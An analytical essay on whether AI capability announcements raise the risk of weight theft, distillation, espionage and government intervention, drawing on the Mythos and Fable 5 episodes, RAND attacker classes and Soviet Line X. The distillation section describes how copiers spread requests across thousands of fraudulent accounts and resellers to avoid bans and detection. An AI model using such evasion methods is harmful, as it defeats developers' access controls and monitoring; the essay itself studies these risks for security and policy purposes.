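# Do public announcements of AI capabilities raise the risk of theft, espionage and state intervention?

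## What a capability announcement is and who reacts to it

A capability announcement is any public statement, demonstration, test result or product launch through which a company tells people what its artificial intelligence systems can do or when it expects more powerful ones. Companies make these announcements mostly for customers, investors and recruits, but thieves, spies and governments can see them too, and the publicity may lead some of these groups to act when they would otherwise have waited or done nothing.

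In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considers powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). In June the US government put export controls on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

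Neither event by itself shows that the announcement was the cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the forum group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Anthropic says the government acted against Fable after learning of a way around the model's safeguards. In both cases a new capability, its release and its announcement came at about the same time, so timing alone can't show which of them caused what followed. Most of the difficulty is in isolating the announcement's marginal effect, which is the change in risk it causes beyond what the capability and its release would have caused anyway.

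### Kinds of announcement

An outsider might learn from an announcement that something is possible, how it is done, who has it, where it is, or when it will be ready, though few announcements reveal all five.

| Kind of announcement | What an outsider mainly learns |
|---|---|
| Test result | That a capability exists, and how strong it is next to other models |
| Demonstration | That a particular task is possible, and sometimes part of the method |
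| Launch | Who has the system, who may use it and from what date |
| Timeline claim (a public prediction of when a given level of AI will be reached) | When the developer expects, or says it expects, the next big step |
| News of an unreleased model | Who has something that the public cannot yet use |
| Funding or data centre news | Where the hardware is or will be, and how much a developer can spend |

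Mythos produced several of these within weeks. Fortune magazine first reported the model's existence after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database. Anthropic's official announcement then described a limited release to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so the public knew some of the places where the model was in use. There were also demonstrations. Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla said it had found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with the model's help. Even an attacker without access to Mythos learns from these results that well-inspected software still contains flaws and that a machine can find them.

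Knowing that something can be done is useful even without knowing how. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) pointed out that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb was possible could make it more likely that someone else would build one. A competitor who knows that an approach works can spend money on it with far less fear of a dead end.

An AI system's methods are better hidden than its capabilities, though not perfectly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses "observability" to mean how well outsiders can detect or infer a technique from a system's behaviour and other external signals. A model's outputs, response times and published results on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) might reveal part of its architecture. Marketing material can also contain technical insights.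 The idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, was easy to notice and reverse-engineer once such models were in use, but a subtle training trick might leave no visible trace.

Timeline claims offer a thief nothing to take, but they matter to people who plan years ahead. A government that believes a rival country will have some decisive system by 2029 has a reason to start its own programme now, whether or not the prediction is right. Hype can have the same effect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Even if he was right, a spy or minister who took the promotion at face value would still have acted on it. Bostrom's paper covers only harm from true information, so exaggeration has to be added to his scheme.

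### Who reacts, and what they want

The people who got into Mythos were closer to hobbyists than to thieves. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* describes a community devoted to finding and testing unreleased models, whose members called their intent exploratory. Such people want an early look at new models, and they learn from an announcement that one exists. Criminals want money or tools that help them get it, such as a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, as "uniquely attractive to malicious actors".

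Rival firms want to catch up without paying the full cost of the research. Much of their response to an announcement is ordinary business, such as deciding what to build next and trying to hire the people who built the original. Some go further. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's chief science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

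Foreign intelligence services may want the same things as rival firms, but they have more patience and much larger resources. Or they may want only an accurate estimate of what another country's systems can do, which a good public test result partly provides. The RAND report sorts attackers into five levels of capacity. Experts consulted for the report thought that approaches that target people, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting careless talk at a conference, were highly feasible for attackers at all five levels, so a developer can't assume that only the best-funded services are a threat.

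A developer's own government wants to use a capability as well as contain it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that US officials had Mythos probe the government's classified systems, where it found vulnerabilities. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models, let it test their safeguards before release, and warn it quickly about misuse. State attention, meaning any government reaction to a developer, therefore ranges from friendly briefings, purchases and tests to orders, export controls and rival programmes, and only some of it is unwelcome to the company.

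Other governments want advance warning of new AI systems and some assurance that they won't lose access to them. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Few countries have such a relationship with an American developer. The rest may first learn from an announcement about a system that could be used to attack or defend their banks, and that another country's officials can switch off.

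### What there is to take, and what governments can control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its most compact and valuable part is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring. A developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's and lets customers send requests to the model. The forum group used Mythos in roughly this way, and nothing in the reporting suggests that its members obtained the weights. News stories often fail to distinguish between using a model without permission and stealing it.

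Distillation, which lies between the two, means training a newer model on an older one's outputs so that it picks up some of the older model's abilities. A developer may legitimately distill its own models, but the dispute between American developers and Chinese firms concerns distillation without permission. The copier needs a great many answers from the model, which any customer can collect without breaking in. Distillation therefore depends heavily on a product's launch and little on what anyone said about it.

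Trade secrets are valuable knowledge that a company keeps from competitors. In AI they include ways of designing a model, choosing its training data and running it cheaply. According to the RAND report, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, whereas a stolen method can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also harder to guard, because many are short enough to explain over the phone. Some lose their value within weeks, when somebody else works them out.

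Governments take an interest in capability announcements because advanced AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military or harmful uses. Biologists have dealt with this problem for longer. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) note in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the same facts about a dangerous pathogen can help someone prepare either a countermeasure or a weapon, and that no clear line separates harmless knowledge from harmful. Likewise, Mozilla used a model that finds security holes in software to fix its browser, and a criminal could use the same model to break into computers.

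Governments can limit the harmful uses with export controls, which are legal limits on passing goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. These controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The order on Fable and Mythos 5, for example, applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

### Attention hazards and signalling hazards

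Bostrom's paper names two ways an announcement could do harm even if it contained no secret. One is an attention hazard, in which the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" raises risk. This can happen even when the ideas or data are already public. Somebody who wants to do damage has countless possible methods and little idea which would work best, so a public discussion that singles out a few saves them a lot of searching. Bostrom's example is a country that concentrates its defensive planning on viral attacks and thereby suggests to its enemies that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

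Lewis and colleagues cite two cases from the history of biological weapons. American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme, and the international repudiation of germ warfare in the Geneva protocols convinced Japan that the Western powers thought such weapons useful. Neither case involved instructions for making the weapons. AI developers do something similar when they warn that their new model is dangerously good at hacking, though some of them also sell access to it.

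Bostrom describes a signalling hazard as the risk created when words and actions "indirectly transmit information about some hidden quality of the sender". In his example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because working on it would make them look foolish, and an important question then goes unstudied. An AI company that announces a model and then withholds it from the public reveals how powerful it believes the model to be, which may interest a foreign intelligence service more than the model's test scores do. A company may also keep quiet about a danger that others needed to hear about because it fears looking boastful or alarmist.

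Bostrom's catalogue describes ways an announcement could cause harm. He says explicitly that it does not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Evidence from each case is needed to show whether harm occurred in one of these ways.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to separate the effect of an announcement from everything that surrounds it:

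1. Did the reaction follow the announcement?
2. Did the people who reacted use the announcement or cite it?
3. Would they have known anyway?
4. Was the release, or access they already had, the real cause?

Timing can rule out an announcement as the cause of a reaction, but it is weak evidence that the announcement was the cause. A reaction within hours of an announcement may rest on preparations that began long before it, and a spy's reaction may take years to come to light. The timing also depends on when the details first became public. For Mythos, that would be when Fortune reported the leaked details, some time before the official announcement.

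Better evidence comes from any record the people who reacted left of their reasons. An order might name a launch, or a defendant's messages might quote a company's blog post. The absence of such a record proves less, because intelligence services don't explain their actions and governments often don't either. According to Anthropic, the letter that imposed the controls on Fable gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had to infer the reason from officials' spoken remarks.

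Whether people would have learned of a capability without an announcement depends on who they are. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing something easy to discover adds little danger when the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already or soon will. Publicity can matter a great deal when the likely misusers are many and unskilled, since a step that is trivial for an expert may be beyond most of them without help. The same applies to governments. American officials had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so they already knew the model existed when the launch post appeared. A small country's cyber agency, or a teenager with a laptop, may have no source except the post.

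News coverage most often skips the last question, which is how much difference the announcement itself made. A contractor with a login can steal from a company whether or not it has issued a press release, and distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, requires access to the model rather than an announcement. The announcement's effect can be judged by comparison with a quiet launch, in which the same model goes to the same customers on the same day without a blog post, interviews or test scores. If the theft or government order would still have happened at the same time, the announcement's marginal effect was close to nothing, however much publicity it received. If it would have happened a year later, the announcement brought it forward by a year, which could matter a lot in a field moving as fast as AI.

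## How publicity changes an attacker's choice of target

A thief may decide to attack a previously unfamiliar developer after reading about its new model, but an intelligence service that has watched a famous laboratory for years already has reasons to attack it. A simple calculation, like the one an investor makes about a risky project, helps show which attackers are close enough to acting that publicity could change their decision.

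### When an attack is worth trying

An attacker who is considering a target has to guess at the chance of success (p), the value of whatever the attack would bring in (V), and the cost of trying (C), which includes staff, tools and the risk of getting caught. The attack is worth trying when

p × V > C

and the expected gain is p × V − C. Because all of these are the attacker's own guesses, exaggeration works as well as truth until somebody sees through it.

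The most obvious effect of an announcement is to raise an attacker's estimate of V. For example, an attacker who knew only that a company trained language models may learn that one of them can find security holes in other people's software. Reports of what a model cost to build also give a rough guide to its worth. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited figures of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights gets the model for the cost of the theft.

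The same weights are worth more to some thieves than to others. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower running costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but less if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that the developer uses internally, especially if it speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to catch up. If so, news of an unreleased model may raise V more than an ordinary launch does, since people who want a launched product can usually pay for access.

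Publicity can also change an attack's chance of success. A list of launch partners gives an attacker more organizations to target, and an interview with a named engineer identifies a person to target with fraudulent emails. But a developer that expects attention can tighten its security beforehand, and a government that learns of the company through the publicity may offer to help.

A demonstration can make an attack easier by sparing attackers the work of finding out which of several hundred companies has something worth taking. But an attack becomes less attractive if the theft of a celebrated model would bring a larger police investigation or make the model harder to sell. Banerjee mentions that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and use it later to recognise a stolen copy.

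Announcements may also affect when an attacker strikes. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one chance at a laboratory, because the developer would tighten its security after the first theft, but adds that there may well be many chances. An attacker with only one chance has a reason to wait for the best model. If a company promises a far more powerful model next spring, the attacker may therefore hold off on stealing the current one and make a more determined attempt when the new one arrives.

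### A criminal group and a foreign state

The figures in this example and the next are illustrative. A criminal group has a 2% chance of success (p = 0.02), and an attack would cost it $2 million. If the group thinks a model is worth $50 million, the average return is 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. The group would expect to lose $1 million, so it leaves the company alone. If an announcement then persuades the group that the model is worth $200 million, the average return rises to $4 million, and the group would expect to gain $2 million.

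The group decides to attack when V passes C ÷ p, which here is $100 million. An announcement that raised its estimate of V from $50 million to $90 million would not have changed its decision. One that raised the estimate from $200 million to $800 million would have made the group keener on an attack it already wanted to try. With an estimate of $50 million, the group would also have broken even if the announcement had doubled its chance of success to 4% or halved its costs to $1 million.

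The discussion so far has assumed that the developer does nothing in response. *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) models a company that can spend money to make a breach less likely, with each further reduction costing more than the last. In the paper's example, keeping the probability at p costs A ÷ p, where A is a constant, and a successful attack costs the company a fixed sum, H. The company minimises the total, p × H + A ÷ p, by choosing p = √(A ÷ H). If H quadruples, the company should therefore halve the probability of a breach.

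The model's value to the criminal group rose fourfold, from $50 million to $200 million. If the developer's potential loss also rose fourfold and the developer followed the formula, p falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the average return is $2 million, and the group breaks even. A developer chooses when to announce, so it can strengthen its security beforehand. It is in a much worse position if it publishes first and hires a security team later.

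Publicity also reaches many groups at once. If ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of breaking in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With fifty groups, it is about 64%. But a group with one good team can attack only one company at a time. If it drops another target to pursue the newly famous company, the announcement has moved the risk from one company to another without adding to the total.

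Suppose that a foreign state's intelligence service values a leading laboratory's work at $5 billion, has a 20% chance of stealing it and would spend $10 million on the operation. The expected return is $1 billion, a hundred times the cost, and the operation would be worthwhile even if the work were worth only a little over $50 million. A launch post that doubles the valuation to $10 billion therefore doesn't change whether the state attacks, but the service might attack sooner, to get the model before other companies match it. If the launch suggests that the laboratory has found better training methods, a service that had planned to copy one model's weights might try to steal those methods instead.

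States also pay less for each attempt than the market price of their tools suggests. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an outsider run code on someone else's machine, which might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence service that already has one pays little to use it again. But even the most capable states have a limited number of top specialists, and RAND describes their most elaborate operations as infrequent. A launch could therefore still lead such a state to give a laboratory higher priority as a target.

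### From hobbyists to intelligence services

RAND's 2024 report divides attackers more finely, into five classes. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, and scored how feasible each would be for each class. They then defined five security levels, each of which should stop most attacks by the class with the same number. The first three columns of the table summarise their scheme, and the last applies the p × V > C calculation to it.

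| Class | Who is in it | Security meant to stop it | What an announcement could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Ordinary cloud protection and multifactor login | Whether they have heard of the target |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Good practice everywhere, with every copy of the weights under watch | Whether the target seems worth more than a passing try |
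| 3 | Crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, and two independent layers of defence | Whether the likely gain covers the cost |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Weights in isolated storage behind special hardware, with four layers | When they act and what they look for |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for production use, and eight layers | Whether the target joins a short list of priorities |

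The experts thought that eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond attackers in classes 1 to 3 but feasible for states. RAND wrote in 2024 that the fifth security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed widely about the top two levels: some thought security level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operation.

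The experts in RAND's 2026 report on trade secrets thought that even weak attackers can often succeed by targeting people. If they are right, p is probably higher for a training method than for a many-terabyte file of weights. Publicity about a new method may then tempt a wider range of attackers than publicity about a new model.

On this reasoning, publicity should matter most when it brings a little-known developer to the notice of weaker attackers, and least when a top intelligence service reads about a famous laboratory. Nobody had valued the little-known developer highly before, so publicity can easily raise an attacker's estimate of its value to the point where an attack seems worthwhile. A young company may have only level 1 or 2 security when that happens.

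The effect of publicity is harder to predict for other combinations of attacker and target. A powerful intelligence service may learn of an obscure start-up from a startling test result and break in easily, so new publicity is dangerous for a poorly defended company, whoever the attacker is. A disgruntled employee, whom RAND puts in class 3 alongside crime syndicates, knows what the company has without any announcement.

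### Why companies announce anyway

Developers accept these risks partly because staying silent makes it harder to raise money. In *Innovation and Communication*, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980) considered a company that needs to sell new shares to fund an investment but can't simply tell buyers the secret that makes the investment a good one. Their fuller treatment, under the same title (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983), concerns several companies competing in research. A company knows its work is going well, but investors don't. It can convince them only by revealing something its competitors can also use, which makes its remaining private knowledge less valuable.

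The natural compromise is partial disclosure, in which a company reveals enough to get a better price for its shares and stops when the next detail would help its rivals more than it would help the share price. Test scores suit this well because they show investors how good an AI model is and give rivals relatively few clues to how it works. Competitors in the 1983 model can use only what the company reveals, but a thief can use the same disclosure to work out where the rest is. A company that thinks only about its competitors will therefore underestimate the harm an announcement may do.

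In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that when disclosure has a cost, companies announce good news and withhold the rest. Economists had long argued, as Verrecchia (2001) recounts in *Essays on Disclosure*, that sellers couldn't hide news from sensible buyers. Buyers who know that a seller has information, but hear nothing, assume that the news is bad and lower their offers. The seller with the best hidden news then does better by disclosing it, which makes the remaining silence look worse, and so on until everyone has disclosed. A cost of disclosure stops this process partway. Verrecchia considers the loss from giving away proprietary information the most convincing such cost.

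Suppose that companies are worth anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and that an announcement costs $10 million in lost secrets. Investors price a silent company at the average value of all the companies that stay silent. If every company worth less than $20 million stays silent, that average is $10 million. A company worth $20 million then ends up with $10 million whether it stays silent or announces and bears the cost, and every company worth more does better by announcing. If the cost doubles to $20 million, the threshold rises to $40 million. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, states the general rule that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold for disclosing.

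If the risk of theft gives companies more to lose by announcing, those with middling results stop announcing, while those with the most impressive results, and presumably the most to steal, continue. This assumes that every company has the same amount to lose, but the best laboratory would probably lose the most from a theft.

Two of the complications in Verrecchia's survey apply well to AI. Investors can't always tell whether a silent company has any news, which makes its silence less suspicious. A laboratory might therefore keep a model secret without harming its fundraising if it has never hinted that the model exists. Some economists have found that a company may be more believable when both investors and competitors are listening. A boast that pleases investors can also provoke competitors, so the company has a reason not to exaggerate. The risk of theft would add to that restraint if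 executives consider it when they approve a launch post.

### Breaches at ordinary companies

Two studies of listed American companies partly test whether disclosure attracts hackers. Some of these companies mention in their annual reports, known as 10-Ks, that they own trade secrets, without revealing the secrets themselves. *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches* (Ettredge, Guo and Li, 2018) examined whether hackers were more likely to break into the companies that mentioned trade secrets.

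*Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets* (American Accounting Association, 2018) covers 39,992 reports that about 7,500 companies filed for the years 2006 to 2014. Of these, 12,542 contained the phrase "trade secret" or "trade secrecy". Across the whole sample, the researchers found 591 breaches in the following year. Companies whose reports mentioned trade secrets were roughly 30% more likely to have a breach.

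Only about 1.5% of all reports preceded a breach. A 30% increase would therefore mean a rate of roughly 1.8% for companies that mentioned trade secrets and 1.4% for the others, or one extra breach for about every 250 reports.

The result is interesting because these companies disclosed so little. The researchers note that acknowledging a trade secret "does not impose any direct proprietary costs on the firm", because competitors learn nothing they can use. In Verrecchia's terms, the disclosure should do the firm almost no harm. If it attracts hackers anyway, then knowing that a secret exists is enough to prompt an attempt to steal it.

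The link was also stronger among younger companies, those with fewer employees, and those in industries not dominated by a few firms. That fits the idea that publicity matters most for little-known targets. The researchers suggest other explanations. Secrets may be worth more to rivals in such industries, or thieves may lack an easier way to get them, such as hiring away employees who know the secrets. The researchers expect the thieves to be well-trained hackers working for other companies, which would put them in RAND's class 3.

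Companies may mention trade secrets because they have them, and hackers may have targeted those secrets without reading a 10-K. Ettredge and colleagues tried to rule this out in four ways, and their result held up each time. They controlled for differences in security, which they estimated by counting terms such as "risk control" and "security breach" in the reports. They compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the influence of its permanent characteristics. They matched companies that mentioned secrets with similar ones that didn't. They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a company mentions secrets but should have no other connection with hacking.

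Even so, none of these methods fully separates the effect of mentioning trade secrets from the effect of having them. A company may start mentioning trade secrets in the same year it acquires one worth stealing, and a comparison with its earlier years would then attribute the secret's effect to the mention. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and an instrumental variable helps only if it is linked to hacking solely through the mentions. Word counts are also a crude measure of how well a company protects itself.

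The reports that mentioned trade secrets and the breaches were also concentrated in different industries. Manufacturers filed about 56.5% of those reports but suffered only about 20% of the breaches, while finance, insurance and real estate companies suffered about 33%. Many of the hackers were probably after customer data, as in the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, and the researchers count confidential customer information as a kind of trade secret. The secrets themselves almost certainly account for some of the 30%, though breaches unrelated to secrets may have lowered the figure.

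Kamiya and colleagues studied companies' visibility rather than their disclosures. Their sample covers 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders took personal information from 224 listed companies. About 0.47% of companies suffered such an attack in any one year. Attacks were more likely at larger companies, members of the Fortune 500 and companies with big institutional shareholders, all traits the researchers treat as signs of visibility. Companies with high market valuations or a large share of intangible assets were also attacked more often, while those with a risk committee on the board were attacked less often.

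This kind of visibility is hard to separate from size. A Fortune 500 company has more customer data to steal, more computers to break into and more employees to trick, so it would be an attractive target even if nobody wrote about it. The researchers had no data on failed attacks. They studied thefts of personal information because state laws require companies to report them, so the study leaves out thefts of designs and methods, which are closer to what an AI developer fears. The visibility finding comes from their 2018 working paper. The abstract of the published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), focuses on how a breach affects a company's value and behaviour.

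Kamiya and colleagues found more attacks on big companies, while Ettredge and colleagues found that disclosure had a stronger effect at small ones. Both findings can be true, because hackers already know about big companies and attack them often, whatever their annual reports contain, while disclosure can draw new attention to a small company. Neither study isolates the effect of disclosure from the effect of having something worth stealing. Ettredge and colleagues made a serious attempt and partly succeeded, while Kamiya and colleagues were asking a different question.

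### How Soviet spies received their orders

Evidence about intelligence services comes from leaked papers instead of statistics. In 1981 France began giving the United States a large collection of documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell. Vetrov worked in Line X, the section that stole Western technology, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997). The papers revealed "shopping lists" of Western items that the powerful Military Industrial Commission (VPK) wanted its spies to get.

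*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) describes how the Soviet lists of Western technology to acquire began with engineers. Soviet rules required designers to compare every major project with the best Western technology before it was approved, and to compare hardware with its foreign counterparts during design. The design bureaus of 12 industries then requested Western documents or hardware that would help them. The VPK turned these requests into lists of requirements, some of which named the company, or even the person, that had the item. It set aside money for the requests and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies, including those of the Soviet Union's East European allies.

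Designers could make these comparisons only if they knew how good Western products were, and much of that information was public. The Pentagon report lists commercial databases, scientific conferences and universities among the Soviet collectors' sources. A French official who studied Vetrov's papers thought the spies got most of their information from open sources. They pieced together weapon secrets from open files at agencies such as NASA, and used contacts at American universities to fill the gaps.

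The lists could be quite specific. In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry requested technical documents on several models of the IBM 370, a commercial mainframe computer, along with operating system data no older than 1974 and information about new IBM projects. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the source. Soviet engineers modelled their own Ryad computers on the 370. Buying such machines had become harder by then because President Nixon restricted exports of powerful computers to the Soviet Union in 1974 (Oleson, 2024).

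Another request, from the early 1980s, was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet collectors got one, and copying its design saved several hundred man-years of work. The VPK also approved more than 50,000 roubles (about $140,000) for documents on the US space shuttle's control system.

In the late 1970s the VPK reserved about half a billion roubles ($1.4 billion) a year for these purchases. By the early 1980s it was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year. Its collectors satisfied about a third, and the rest stayed on the lists. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, recalled that one might pay an engineer $100,000 for something that cost $5 million. At that price, an operation breaks even with a 2% chance of success.

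According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, about 76% of the documents and hardware that Soviet officials judged most significant for their military research were probably classified, under export control or otherwise restricted. This seems at odds with the French official's remark about open sources, but they could both be right if open material mainly showed the Soviets what existed and who had it, and spies then went after the parts that weren't public. American officials also disagreed about the scale of the damage. The Air & Space Forces Association quotes a former White House intelligence official who recalled that the FBI thought people were overstating the losses.

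Publicity did not create the Soviet Union's demand for Western technology. Line X took shape in the 1930s, long before the IBM 370 existed, and the VPK paid for espionage every year whatever American companies announced. Open information seems to have affected what the spies looked for, and announcements play the same role for the state in the illustrative example. None of the published list entries links a request to a particular press release or trade-show demonstration, so they can't show how much later a request would have come if an American company had kept quiet.

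## Copying and unauthorised use of AI models after launches

The published Soviet lists never linked a request to a particular press release, but an AI company can sometimes see a competitor react to a launch almost as it happens. A developer that sells access to a model keeps records of the queries it receives, including those from people trying to copy the model. Much of what outsiders know about distillation comes from those records.

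### How answers become training data

Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants to train a model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, has to go through an intermediary. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some resellers run networks of fraudulent accounts, spread requests across them and several cloud platforms, and replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

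The copier picks a skill it wants, such as data analysis, and sends thousands of variations of the same kind of question. It stores each answer with its question, throws out the poor ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. With enough good examples, that model learns to answer questions outside the collection. Any one request looks like ordinary work, so Anthropic checks for volume, repetition and a narrow focus on whatever is most useful for training.

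The stronger model can also write tasks or mark attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude to mark attempts and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. A model can learn more from such reasoning than from the answer alone.

A launch post contains far too few samples of a model's output to train another model on. At most, someone who wants to copy the model can learn from the post which model to query and what to ask it about.

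Copying is also cheap. Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of output from Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, a billion tokens cost $50,000 and ten billion cost $500,000, though the copier also has to pay for its questions, its resellers and the training. These sums are small compared with the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. A developer that can get access will therefore find distillation worth trying at almost any plausible estimate of the model's value, so publicity that raises the estimate will do little to change its decision.

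### MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax (about four-fifths), over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek (about 1%). According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's ability to code and to carry out long tasks with software tools. DeepSeek's interests included reasoning and ways to answer politically sensitive questions without offending Chinese censors.

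Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check much of this. The company also has a stake in the matter, since it supports export controls on AI chips and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. However, it says industry partners saw some of the same activity on their own platforms. OpenAI also told members of Congress that month that it had evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*.

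Anthropic used public information to help identify the copiers. It matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's public product plans.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that a launch can quickly change a copier's behaviour. The evidence is much better than a journalist's inference from the timing of two events, because Anthropic measured the reaction directly.

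But the campaign was already under way, so the launch redirected the copying rather than starting it. Nothing Anthropic published shows how MiniMax's engineers heard about the new model. They may have read the launch post, seen a new name in the list of available models, or heard about it from a reseller. A company sending that many requests would soon have noticed a new model even without the post.

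The announcement probably brought forward MiniMax's switch to the new model by a matter of days. If Anthropic had added the model to its catalogue without a blog post or test scores, MiniMax would presumably still have tried it and switched, perhaps some days later because it would have had more testing to do. If Anthropic had announced the model without releasing it, MiniMax would have had no new model to send its traffic to. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a British government estimate that American developers are about eight months ahead of the best Chinese open models, so a few days is short by comparison.

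More than half of MiniMax's traffic stayed on older models, so these were evidently still worth copying. The episode doesn't show whether the launch also attracted copiers who had never used Claude before. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare the number of new campaigns in the weeks after each launch with the number in quieter weeks.

### Six companies and many models

Anthropic later accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, of another campaign, which used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions in six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined, but it averages only about 27 interactions per account per day, which a busy human customer might easily match.

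In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations by company. The table shows them beside Anthropic's counts, which may refer to different campaigns.

| Company | When, according to the agencies | What the agencies say it took | Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude |
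|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Training data from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Answers from Claude and GPT-5 for its Qwen models | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | No date reported | Written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning | Over 13 million |
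| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning and coding ability | None reported |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | None reported |

The agencies also said that DeepSeek had queried four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4, while Moonshot had queried 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Companies that query so many models seem to use whatever they can access, not just the most famous launches. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. If that is right, demand for American models' answers is as steady as Soviet demand for Western hardware was, and it would continue even if American AI companies announced nothing for a year.

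### Could Moonshot have used Fable 5 for K3?

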